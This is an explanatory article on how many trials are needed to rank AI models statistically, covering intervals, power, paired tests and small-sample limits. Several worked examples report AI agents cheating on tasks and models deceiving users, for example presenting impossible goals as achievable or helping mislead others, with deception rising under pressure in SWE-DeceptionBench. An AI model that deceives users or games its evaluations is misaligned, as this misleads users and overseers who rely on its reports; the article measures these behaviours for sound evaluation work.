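# How Many Trials Are Needed to Rank AI Models from Different Providers

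## What is a counted trial, and what does a score estimate?

An evaluation of an AI model is a test. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, judges each attempt by a fixed rule, and publishes the share of attempts in which the model succeeded, refused or cheated, depending on what is being tested. Companies that build models, governments, universities and specialist firms all run evaluations. Many evaluations cover several models, and it is natural to list the results from best percentage to worst.

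Some of the order in such a list may be due to luck. Another set of tasks, or the same tasks on another day, might have put the second model ahead of the first. We can use decades-old statistical methods to work out how many test runs it takes to rule out luck, but first we have to know what counts as a test run and what the percentage measures.

### From the bank to the percentage

The unit is the *trial*, one run of one model on one task, scored once. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word in much the same sense and recommends several trials per task because a model's outputs vary between runs. A model has its own success rate on each task, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, so it may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An evaluation's fixed set of tasks is its *bank*.

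*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) is a 107-task biosecurity test for AI agents (models that carry out work in many steps, using tools). It tested ten models from four companies, six of them under two different harnesses and the other four under one, which made 16 combinations of model and harness. A harness is the software through which a model opens files and runs code. Each combination attempted every task three times, for 321 trials per combination and 5,136 in all. Of these, 4,627 produced a verdict, and the other 509, about one in ten, produced nothing that could be scored.

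The 4,627 are *counted trials*, the ones left after the evaluators removed failed, blocked or invalid runs. A published percentage is usually the number of successes divided by the number of counted trials. The design had 321 trials per score, but on average only about 289 were counted, and some scores may have lost more trials than others.

Evaluators leave some trials out of the count for mundane reasons. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot test of how well models find evidence, excluded three of its 70 runs instead of scoring them as zero. Two answers cited sentences that did not exist, and a third contained expressions that the format did not allow. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a survey of AI models, began with 3,330 calls and lost 70 to technical failures and 40 to unreadable or incomplete replies. It also dropped ten valid answers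 because the researchers could not assign the developers of two models to a region of the world. Apparent successes need checking as well. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff at the British government's AI Security Institute review the records of runs by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores they publish. These decisions about what to count can change a model's rank, however many trials there are.

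A run counts as one trial even if several judges score it. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents played a game in which one of four rooms is a "death room" and only one agent knows which. Three other models judged each run by labelling the messages. A fixed rule turned each judge's labels into a category of honest or deceptive behaviour, and the majority category became the run's result. Each of the eight models held the secret in 49 runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in three of them (6%).

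### The rate behind the score

Suppose model A attempts 50 different tasks once each and succeeds in 30. Its score of 60% is an exact record of those runs, but only an estimate of how often the model would succeed in general, which is what people usually run an evaluation to learn. In *evalci*, a paper describing a software library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) treats an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result and criticizes most of the literature for treating it as a plain measurement. When a model answers partly at random, its score can change between runs of the same test by more than the reported gap between two different models.

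"In general" can mean two things, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's success rate on exactly the tasks in the bank, while *generalized accuracy* is its success rate across the wider population of similar tasks.

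A model's success rate on a task bank can be much more certain than its rate on similar tasks. Suppose model A always solves the same 30 tasks in a bank of 50 and never solves the other 20. Every repeat of the test gives 30 out of 50, so there is no uncertainty about its rate on this bank. Its rate on similar tasks is still quite uncertain, because a different 50 tasks might have included 25 or 35 that it can solve. Intervals for the rate on similar tasks are therefore wider. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work by Keller and colleagues, says that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the bank but not on the wider population of tasks.

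NIST lets the evaluator choose the target and asks only for an explicit definition. When people compare companies' models, they nearly always have the wider target in mind, which is performance on the whole population of similar tasks, because no customer will give the model the particular 50 tasks in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the usual formulas for this target by assuming that the tasks are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. But people write or collect the tasks in real banks, and the formulas don't measure how well those tasks represent the wider population.

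### What 30 out of 50 shows

The *standard error* of a score is, roughly, the typical distance between the score and the underlying rate. For trials that end in either success or failure, Miller gives it as

√(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score and n the number of counted trials. With s = 0.6 and n = 50 this is √(0.24/50), or 0.069: about seven percentage points.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, if the evaluation were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the underlying rate. Miller calculates it as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 46% to 74% for model A. Casey and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which consists of the underlying rates that would make 30 out of 50 an unsurprising result, and runs from 46% to 72%. The two methods give similar intervals here, but they can differ considerably when a score is close to 0% or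 100%. For example, three models in *Four Bridges* behaved deceptively in all 49 of their runs. Miller's formula would give each a standard error of zero, and so an interval containing only 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

Either way the interval for model A is wide. A model that succeeds half the time could easily have scored 60% on 50 tasks, and so could one that succeeds 70% of the time. (If the target is the rate on those exact 50 tasks, the interval is wider than it needs to be, as NIST points out, because it allows for a choice of tasks that is no longer in question.)

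Suppose a second model, B, succeeds in 35 of 50 trials, for a score of 70%, ten points higher than A's. A *significance test* calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least that large if the two models had the same true success rate. If that rate were 65% for both, they would finish five or more successes apart in about a third of such evaluations, so B's lead is weak evidence that B is better. Evaluators conventionally call a difference significant only when luck would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. This threshold sets the *false-positive rate*, which means that tests of two equally good models will still find a significant difference about one time in 20.

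An evaluation can also make the opposite mistake and miss a difference that exists. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If the true rates of A and B are 60% and 70%, an evaluation with 50 trials of each model will detect the difference less than one time in five. A finding of "no significant difference" would then be very weak evidence that the models perform equally, because that result was likely whether or not they differed. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power, which takes several times as many trials for a gap of this size.

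### Four things to have more of

An evaluator who wants more reliable results can use more attempts at each task, more tasks, more sources, or more models. Each kind of increase supports a different claim, though reports tend to describe them all as a larger sample.

More attempts per task improve the estimate of the model's rate on the bank's own tasks more than the estimate of its rate on the wider set of tasks the bank is meant to represent. Miller divides the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into a part that comes from the choice of tasks and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on each task. Repetition reduces only the second part. In his worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can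 cut it by more than two thirds.

More tasks shrink both parts, and so support a claim about tasks like those in the bank, provided that the new tasks are new in substance, which they often are not. MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, has 2,500 questions, but these are translations of 250 problems. A model that misunderstands a problem in one language is likely to misunderstand it in another. The *source* of a group of tasks is what they have in common, which in MGSM is the original problem and elsewhere may be a template, a code repository or a simulated world. Evaluators need more sources, not just more tasks from the same ones, to show that a result holds beyond the particular problems or repositories they used.

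Any claim about models in general, or about one company's models as a group, requires testing more models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states the principle as "the independent unit follows the claim." Its example is whether benchmark results predict how many defects AI systems leave in legal research. To answer that across systems, one has to count systems, or lineages of related systems, and asking the same two models ten thousand more questions does not increase that count.

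### Separating, ranking and the verdict on companies

*Separating* two models means showing, at a stated error rate, which one has the higher true rate. *Ranking* several models means placing them all in one order, which requires separating every neighbouring pair.

If a third model, C, succeeds in 47 of 50 trials, or 94%, then fifty trials per model are enough to separate C from both A and B, but not A from B. A table would still list C first, B second and A third, although the data support only C's position.

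A ranking of models from different companies can also be read as a ranking of the companies. The company that develops a model is its *provider*, and the related models that one provider releases under one name, such as Claude or GPT, form a *model family*. A company that only runs another's model on its own computers is a *host*, though usage varies. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* drew on 33 developers and 64 hosts, and calls the hosts providers. Ranking two versions of the same model in the wrong order may waste some of an engineer's time, but an error between providers can affect who wins a contract. NIST lists procurers among the people for whom its statistical advice is relevant.

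Press coverage of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how quickly people turn scores for models into judgments about companies. The security firm Gray Swan launched the tracker, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the table covers 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that the seven lowest rates all belonged to those two providers. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The article mentions that the intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%) but calls the pattern clear.

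The difference between the two ends of the table is clear enough, but the pattern among companies is much less tidy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, within the 8.0% to 19.5% range of Google's Gemini 4 models, while Google's models overall range from 8.0% to 62.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* lists Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among those struggling, with scores in double figures, but leaves out Claude Opus 5, whose score is also in double figures. In *Four Bridges*, the order did not follow provider at all. The rate of deceptive behaviour ranged from 59% to 100% among three Claude models and from 6% to 90% among three GPT models.

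## How many trials does it take to separate two models?

If models A and B have true success rates of 60% and 70%, an evaluator needs 354 trials of each, rather than 50, to separate them four times out of five. The same calculation works for any pair of success rates.

### From error rates to a number of trials

Suppose that each model attempts its own randomly chosen tasks, so that one model's luck has no bearing on the other's. Call the true success rates p1 and p2, and the number of counted trials per model n. Each score then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When we subtract one independent score from another their variances add, so the standard error of the gap between the scores is

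√([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n)

At the usual 5% false-positive rate, an observed gap between two models is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

The power determines how far the true gap must lie above that threshold. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would detect it only half the time, because luck would push the observed gap below the threshold as often as above it. For 80% power the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, which makes 2.80 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

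n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

With 354 trials each of A and B, the standard error of the gap is about 3.6 points, so the observed gap has to exceed 7 points to separate the models. The true gap of 10 points is 3 points, or 0.84 standard errors, above that threshold. With 50 trials each, the threshold is 18.6 points, nearly twice the true gap.

| True success rates | Trials per model for 80% power | Trials per model for 90% power |
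|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 121 |
| 60% and 70% | 354 | 473 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 515 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 2,091 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,804 | 13,124 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 263 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 578 |

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* also points out. A 20-point gap takes 91 trials, a 10-point gap takes 385, and a 5-point gap takes 1,562. The rule is approximate because changing one of the rates also changes the variance. For example, separating 10% from 15% takes 683 trials, about three and a half times as many as separating 10% from 20%.

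A gap of a given size is easier to detect near 0% or 100% than near 50%, where the variance, p(1 − p), is largest. This helps with tests of rare misbehaviour, though the gaps between models are often smaller in those tests. Raising power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more trials, and lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more.

The formula is standard in medical research. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) uses it to compare 30% with 50%, and gets 91 per group from the formula and 93 from the software. Small differences like this are normal. Some programs first convert the rates to another scale, and the version in *Statistical primer* uses the average of the two rates to set the threshold. All these versions rely on a normal approximation, which Gan considers appropriate when each group is expected to produce at least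 five successes and five failures. Smaller counts call for exact tests.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

Often the bank already exists and the evaluator wants to know what it can show. Turning the formula round gives the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that the design detects with the chosen power:

2.80 × √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n)

When both models' success rates are near 50%, the minimum detectable difference is about 200/√n percentage points, where n is the number of trials per model. That is 20 points for 100 trials and 10 points for 400. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* applies a similar formula to some well-known benchmarks, assuming that one of the models succeeds half the time. The minimum detectable difference is 33 points for the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (30 problems), 15 for HumanEval (164 programming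 tasks), 8.8 for SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and 2.8 for MATH (5,000 problems). The biosecurity test *BioSecBench-Refusal* had about 289 counted trials per score, which would give about 12 points if the trials were independent. The actual figure is higher because the trials include three attempts at the same task, which are not independent.

A test can still detect smaller differences, just less reliably. At 70% of the minimum detectable difference it succeeds about half the time.

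The evaluator should choose the gap for the formula before seeing any results, usually the smallest difference that would affect a decision. Gan warns that researchers who take the expected difference from a pilot study may overestimate it and so run too few trials. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap doesn't help, because it adds nothing to the result of the significance test. When the gap just reaches significance, the calculated power is always 50%.

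### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Most evaluations give every model the same tasks, which makes a *paired comparison* possible. If the task bank happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, but the gap between them may barely change. The calculation above leaves this out, so it overstates the uncertainty in the gap whenever the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

In a paired comparison the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task. The difference is 1 if only the first model succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they both succeed or both fail. The average of these differences is the gap between the scores, and their variance is

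p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) − 2ρ√(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. If ρ is zero, this is the same as the variance for separate tasks. The more the models succeed and fail together, the smaller it becomes.

The usual significance test for such data is *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. Suppose A succeeds on 60 of 100 shared tasks and B on 70, and they disagree on 20. B must then have won 15 of the disagreements and A five. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any given disagreement. To test whether a split of 15 to 5 is too uneven for that, we divide the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum. The result is 10/√20, or 2.24, which exceeds 1.96, so B's lead is significant.

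The models could also get the same scores while disagreeing on many more tasks. If their successes were unrelated, we would expect them to disagree on about 46 tasks, with B winning 28 and A 18. The same calculation then gives 1.47, so B's ten-point lead is not significant.

The minimum detectable difference therefore depends on the pair of models as well as on the question bank. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, injecting evidence gained 3.0 points and selecting different frames gained 3.5 points on the same number of questions. The smaller gain was more informative because injecting evidence changed the outcome on far fewer questions.

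Robert Connor published a formula for the number of shared tasks in 1987. With d for the share of tasks on which the models disagree and δ for the true gap, it is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))²/δ²

When the models are close, δ² is tiny compared with d, and the formula reduces to about 7.85 × d/δ², so the number of tasks is proportional to the rate of disagreement. According to Sabr Research, separating a model that scores 80% from one that scores 82% takes 6,039 trials per model on separate tasks. On shared tasks it takes 4,904 if the models agree on 75% of them, and 1,372 if they agree on 93%.

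*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) works through a comparison of two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results. If the results were uncorrelated, the variance of the differences would be 0.2275 + 0.24 = 0.4675, and the evaluator would need about 1,470 trials per model. The correlation lowers the variance to 0.327 and the requirement to 1,028 shared tasks, which is 30% fewer. The models' results differ on 33% of tasks, compared with 47% if they were uncorrelated.

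Real models can be more alike than that. Kotawala compared five small open-weight models with one another on four benchmarks, and in the median comparison the paired design needed less than half as many tasks as the unpaired one. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.3 to 5.4. He also used the method to check published leaderboards and found that many neighbouring models were too close to separate.

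Even with pairing, a very small bank can't separate closely matched models. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 items, and its five best systems disagree on only 3.6% of them, or about 12. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the minimum detectable difference between those systems is 3.6 points, and a system would have to win all 12 disagreements to lead by that much. The largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points. *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language because each language has only about 26 items.

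*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, had 60 paired tasks per benchmark. With that many tasks, a method whose true effect was to fix 5% of tasks and spoil none would have produced a significant result only 7.9% of the time. Detecting that effect with 80% power would have taken 157 tasks.

The choice of test also makes a modest difference. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compared several versions and found that the exact conditional test and the continuity-corrected test need more pairs than the ordinary one. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 tasks, designed for 80% power, the ordinary test typically reached 79%, while the other two reached 76%.

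### A mistake that halves the answer

An evaluator who only has a calculator for unpaired comparisons can estimate the number of tasks for a paired one by multiplying the calculator's answer by 1 − ρ. In Kotawala's example, this works well if the calculator gives the full number per model, since 1,471 × 0.7 is 1,030, almost exactly the correct number. But he found that it is easy to start from 736 instead, which gives 515 tasks, half the correct number. With 515 tasks, the comparison would have about 51% power, so the evaluator would be about as likely to miss the difference as to find it.

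The figure of 736 allows for luck in only one of the two scores. It would be right for comparing one model with a fixed target, such as a required pass rate of 60%, but comparing two models requires allowing for luck in both. Kotawala proved that, for close models, leaving out the luck in one score gives almost exactly half the number of trials needed. He does not claim that published evaluations have made this mistake.

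He lists two popular tools, G*Power and the R package pwr, among those that return 736, but their documentation contradicts this. The *pwr vignette* compares 55% with 50% and gets 1,565 per group, which is the full number. *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software* compares 30% with 10% and gets 62 per group, when half the required number would be about 30. The pwr package gives half the required number only when the user chooses its function for testing one sample against a fixed rate.

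The danger is probably in choosing the wrong function or formula. An easy check is to enter 50% and 60%. An answer between 385 and 388 is the number of trials needed per model in an unpaired comparison, while an answer of about 194 is only half the number needed.

### How power analysis reached language models

In 2020, before chatbots became popular, Card and colleagues made the case for power analysis in language research, arguing that many comparisons in the field were too small. Sabr Research repeats one of their examples, in which a typical translation test of 2,000 sentences had only about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a common translation score. Miller applied these methods to evaluating large language models in 2024, and later work usually starts from his paper.

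He recommends that evaluators compare models question by question whenever they can, and publish the size of each gap, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. Before running an evaluation, they should calculate whether it is large enough to test the hypothesis they care about. His formula for the number of questions also allows for repeated attempts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB)/δ²

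Here ω² measures how much the difference between the models' underlying success rates varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure each model's inconsistency on a given question, and KA and KB are the numbers of attempts. (Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but Miller says explicitly that it assumes a paired analysis.)

In Miller's main example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when the models' inconsistency is zero and ω² is 1/9. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. The 1/9 seems to be a slip. He assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes ω² equal to 1/12 and reduces the requirement to 727 questions. His advice is still reasonable as a rough guide to detecting 3-point differences, but it is based on hypothetical conditions, and detecting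 a 1-point difference would take nine times as many questions.

In another of his examples, which has 198 questions and inconsistent models, making ten attempts per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Others have since turned the calculations into software. Kotawala published a package called llm-power, and Basile, Sarvazyan and González, in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, introduce a similar library called sk-power.

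### Why overlapping intervals do not make two models equal

People often conclude that two scores don't differ significantly because their confidence intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this as a common misinterpretation.

Suppose two independent scores have the same standard error. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its score, so the intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the gap is only √2 times that of a single score, so the gap is significant once it reaches 2.77 times a single score's standard error. Scores between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors apart therefore differ significantly even though their intervals overlap.

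Miller's paper compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. On the 5,000 problems of MATH, Galleon scores 65.5% and Dreadnought 63.0%. Their confidence intervals, about 64.2% to 66.8% and 61.7% to 64.3%, overlap slightly, but the interval for the paired difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. That excludes zero, so Galleon is significantly better. On the 164 tasks of HumanEval, Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points, a larger gap, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

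Even people who know about this mistake can make it. Eisele, Rhoda and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a review of household health surveys, correctly explain that a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap. They then say that a rise in vaccination coverage in Ethiopia from 20% to 24% is unlikely to be significant because the intervals overlap. Their conclusion is probably right, but it follows from the size of the rise, about 1.7 standard errors, and not from the overlap.

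An interval for the difference between two models is better than a separate interval for each. This matters most when the models share tasks, because separate intervals don't account for how often both models succeeded on the same task. An interval for the difference that includes zero may also include differences large enough to matter.

### A near-tie and a clear difference

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for deception in software engineering. In the *active deception* tasks, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof that a program has no defects, and the model deceives if it recognizes the problem but presents the goal as achievable. In the *passive deception* tasks, the user openly asks for help misleading someone, for example by reporting a failed software release as a success, and the model deceives if it helps. Without any added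 reward or pressure, each model gave 120 responses to each type of task.

| Model | Active deception | Passive deception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 120 (3.33%) | 0 of 120 (0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 120 (2.50%) | 53 of 120 (44.17%) |

The active rates do not separate the models. If they were the true rates, the two-sample formula gives about 6,400 independent trials per model to detect the difference. With 120 independent trials and one model at 2.5%, the other would have to deceive about 12% of the time for the evaluation to have 80% power. Pairing the responses by task doesn't help, because Claude Opus 4.8 has exactly one more deceptive response than GPT-5.5, and a difference of one is never significant under McNemar's test, however many tasks both models failed.

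The labels add some uncertainty too. An AI judge decided which responses were deceptive, and it agreed with the final human label on 46 of the 50 responses checked from the active tasks. Relabeling one of Claude's four deceptive responses as not deceptive would produce a tie, and relabeling two would reverse the order.

The models clearly differ on passive deception, with 53 disagreements that all favour Claude Opus 4.8. The 120 responses may not be independent, because they come from 60 tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version, and a model that helps with a deceptive request in one language may well help in the other. But the difference is still clear when we count tasks instead of responses. The 53 deceptive responses must come from at least 27 different tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 did not deceive on any of them. If the models were equally prone to deception, a split of 27 to 0 would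 be as unlikely as 27 fair coin tosses all landing the same way.

The near-tie on active deception also disappeared when the researchers put pressure on the models in the same tasks, for instance by describing bad consequences if the model failed to deliver. GPT-5.5's rate of active deception rose to 55.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's was 1.7%.

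## What can a few dozen trials show, and what can they not?

The usual formulas for error bars and sample sizes assume a fairly large number of trials. Many evaluations, especially those with difficult tasks, have too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, and the AIME mathematics competition, which has 15 problems. FrontierMath has around 300 problems, but they fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Expert tasks are expensive to write and check. CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts with expert labels, cost an estimated $2 million.

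### Why the usual error bar is too short

The CLT in the title is the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, which is why Miller's 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. With few trials, the bell curve may fit badly, and the observed score, which the formula uses to calculate the standard error, may be far from the true rate.

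Bowyer and colleagues measured the effect by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time, but with 100 questions it did so only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same setup gives about 87% for 30 questions, 77% for 10 and 50% for 3.

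These figures are averages, and most of the problems occur when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model's true rate is 50%, the usual interval from 30 trials contains it about 96% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, the interval contains it only 78% of the time, mainly because more than a fifth of such evaluations record no successes, and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Evaluators who measure cheating or deception often work in this range.

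Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed results and measures how much the score varies between them. If all the observed results are successes, so are all the new samples, and the interval again has no width. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

### Intervals that work with few trials

The Wilson interval corrects the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed score. It contains every rate p for which

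|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where s is the score and n the number of trials. A score of 100% no longer makes the standard error zero, because a candidate rate of 90% has a standard error of its own. For a true rate of 5% and 30 trials, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 94% of the time.

The *exact*, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the actual probability of each number of successes instead of the bell curve. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. The third option is a Bayesian interval. The evaluator starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, updates on the results, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

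Suppose a model succeeds in 19 of 20 trials. The usual interval is 85% to 105%, which includes impossible rates. The Wilson interval is 76% to 99%, and the exact interval is 75% to 99.9%. If the model succeeds in all 20, the usual interval shrinks to the single value 100%, while the Wilson interval starts at 84% and the exact one at 83%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems, intervals that extended past 100% and intervals with no width, in a real 20-question test of how well models use tools.

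They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model, and Bayesian intervals for the difference between two. The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than the other. For models A and B, which succeeded in 30 and 35 of their 50 trials each, it gives B about an 85% chance of being better, assuming all success rates were equally likely before the trials. This figure comes from the same weak evidence as the "not significant" result, though it sounds stronger.

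The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because the researchers drew the true rates from the same even spread that the method assumes. They therefore tried other distributions, including ones in which models usually do very well or very badly. The Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. The paper's title warns against the usual method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but the researchers do not propose a fixed number of trials at which it becomes safe. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and work just as well on large question banks.

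### The smallest samples that can separate two models

Some evaluations are so small that even the most extreme result would not be significant. The usual test for small unpaired samples is *Fisher's exact test*, which holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how likely it is that chance alone would produce a split between the models at least as uneven as the one observed.

Suppose A fails all three of its trials and B succeeds in all three. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six trials are the successes, and if the models are equally good, all 20 are equally likely. Only two are this lopsided, one favouring each model. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme, is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With four trials each and the same complete split, there are 70 ways, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.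 Fisher's test therefore cannot separate two models at that threshold when both have fewer than four trials.

Fisher's test is stricter than it needs to be. If two models both succeed half the time, the chance that one succeeds in all four of its trials and the other fails in all four is less than 1%, although the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. A test that George Barnard proposed in 1945 does not hold the total number of successes fixed. It gives a p-value of 0.031 when one model succeeds in all three of its trials and the other fails in all three, so the minimum would be three trials each.

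The choice between three and four trials hardly matters in practice, because these minimums apply only to a perfect split, where one model succeeds every time and the other always fails. Even if A succeeds 10% of the time and B 90%, four trials each will produce a perfect split only 43% of the time.

The limits are more of a problem for rare behaviour. Suppose two models have 20 trials each and the first never cheats. If the second cheats four times, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.11, and if it cheats five times, 0.047. So the difference is significant at the 0.05 level only if the second model cheats in at least a quarter of its trials. A model whose true rate is 25% will cheat at least five times in 20 trials only 59% of the time.

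With 100 trials each, a model that never cheats can be distinguished only from one that cheats at least six times. If two models are equally honest and have the same number of trials, each cheating run is about equally likely to come from either. Five cheating runs would then all come from the same model by luck about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. More trials lower the cheating rate needed to tell the models apart, but not the number of cheating runs.

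The same arithmetic applies to paired comparisons. If two models disagree on five tasks and one of them wins all five, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With six it is 0.031. An evaluator therefore needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 0.05 level, whether the bank has 60 tasks or 6,000. Under the ordinary version of McNemar's test, four wins to none would be enough, because the statistic is 4/√4, or 2, just over the threshold of 1.96. But the exact p-value for that result is 0.125, and the exact version is more reliable with so few disagreements.

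### A test that could not succeed

The six-task minimum explains why the 60-task design in *Consistency Is Not Correction* had so little power to detect an improvement on 5% of tasks. Five percent of 60 is only three tasks, while 5% of the 157 tasks the study found necessary is nearly eight. With 60 tasks, even an improvement on 10% would have been significant only 56% of the time.

One part of the study tested methods that replace a model's answer when it seems unreliable. The model had already solved 56 of the 60 school mathematics problems, so a method could fix at most four answers. Fixing all four without changing any correct answers gives a p-value of 0.125, which means even a perfect method would have failed the significance test. The researcher recommends counting the original model's errors before running such an experiment.

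The same limit applies when comparing models from different companies. If the leading model fails only five tasks in a bank, an evaluator cannot use that bank to show that a rival is better, however good the rival is, because the rival can beat the leader on at most five tasks. The evaluator needs harder tasks, or many more of them.

The study also shows how a bootstrap can make a small result look more certain than it is. In a simulated household, a method that takes the most common of several answers solved four tasks that the model alone had failed, and failed none that the model alone had solved. The bootstrap interval for the improvement was 1.7 to 13.3 percentage points. It had to exclude zero, because a new sample of 60 tasks drawn from these results will miss all four improvements only 1.6% of the time, and the bottom of a 95% interval is set at 2.5%. The improvement is not significant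 by the exact test. The researcher calls it a hypothesis for a larger study, which seems right.

### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. To find out how high the true rate could still be, suppose that a model misbehaves in a proportion p of trials. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of

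1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 divided by n. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would have happened less than 5% of the time.

| Trials with no failures | One-sided 95% bound | Top of 95% Wilson interval | Top of 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

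The one-sided bound is lower because it applies the whole 5% allowance for error to the rate's upper limit. An ordinary two-sided interval reserves half of that allowance for the lower limit, which is pointless when the count is zero.

A bound of 3% may be too high for a system in constant use. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's advice on cheating by AI agents: "The rate to aim for is very close to 0%." The rate should be that low because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. With 50 chances a day, an agent that cheats 3% of the time will cheat at least once on 78% of days, and it has about a 5% chance of completing a 100-trial test without cheating. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no cheating, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

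These figures assume independent trials. In another experiment in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, none of 90 outcomes changed when a checking method was applied to a model's answers. If the 90 trials were independent, the upper bound on the rate of change would be 3.3%. But they covered only 26 distinct tasks, so the study used 26 in the formula and got 10.9%.

### The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

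Low cheating rates make models hard to rank. In its launch announcement for the Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan (2026) named five models from OpenAI and Anthropic as having the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, but Google's best model had a rate of 8.0%, which is below the top of that range.

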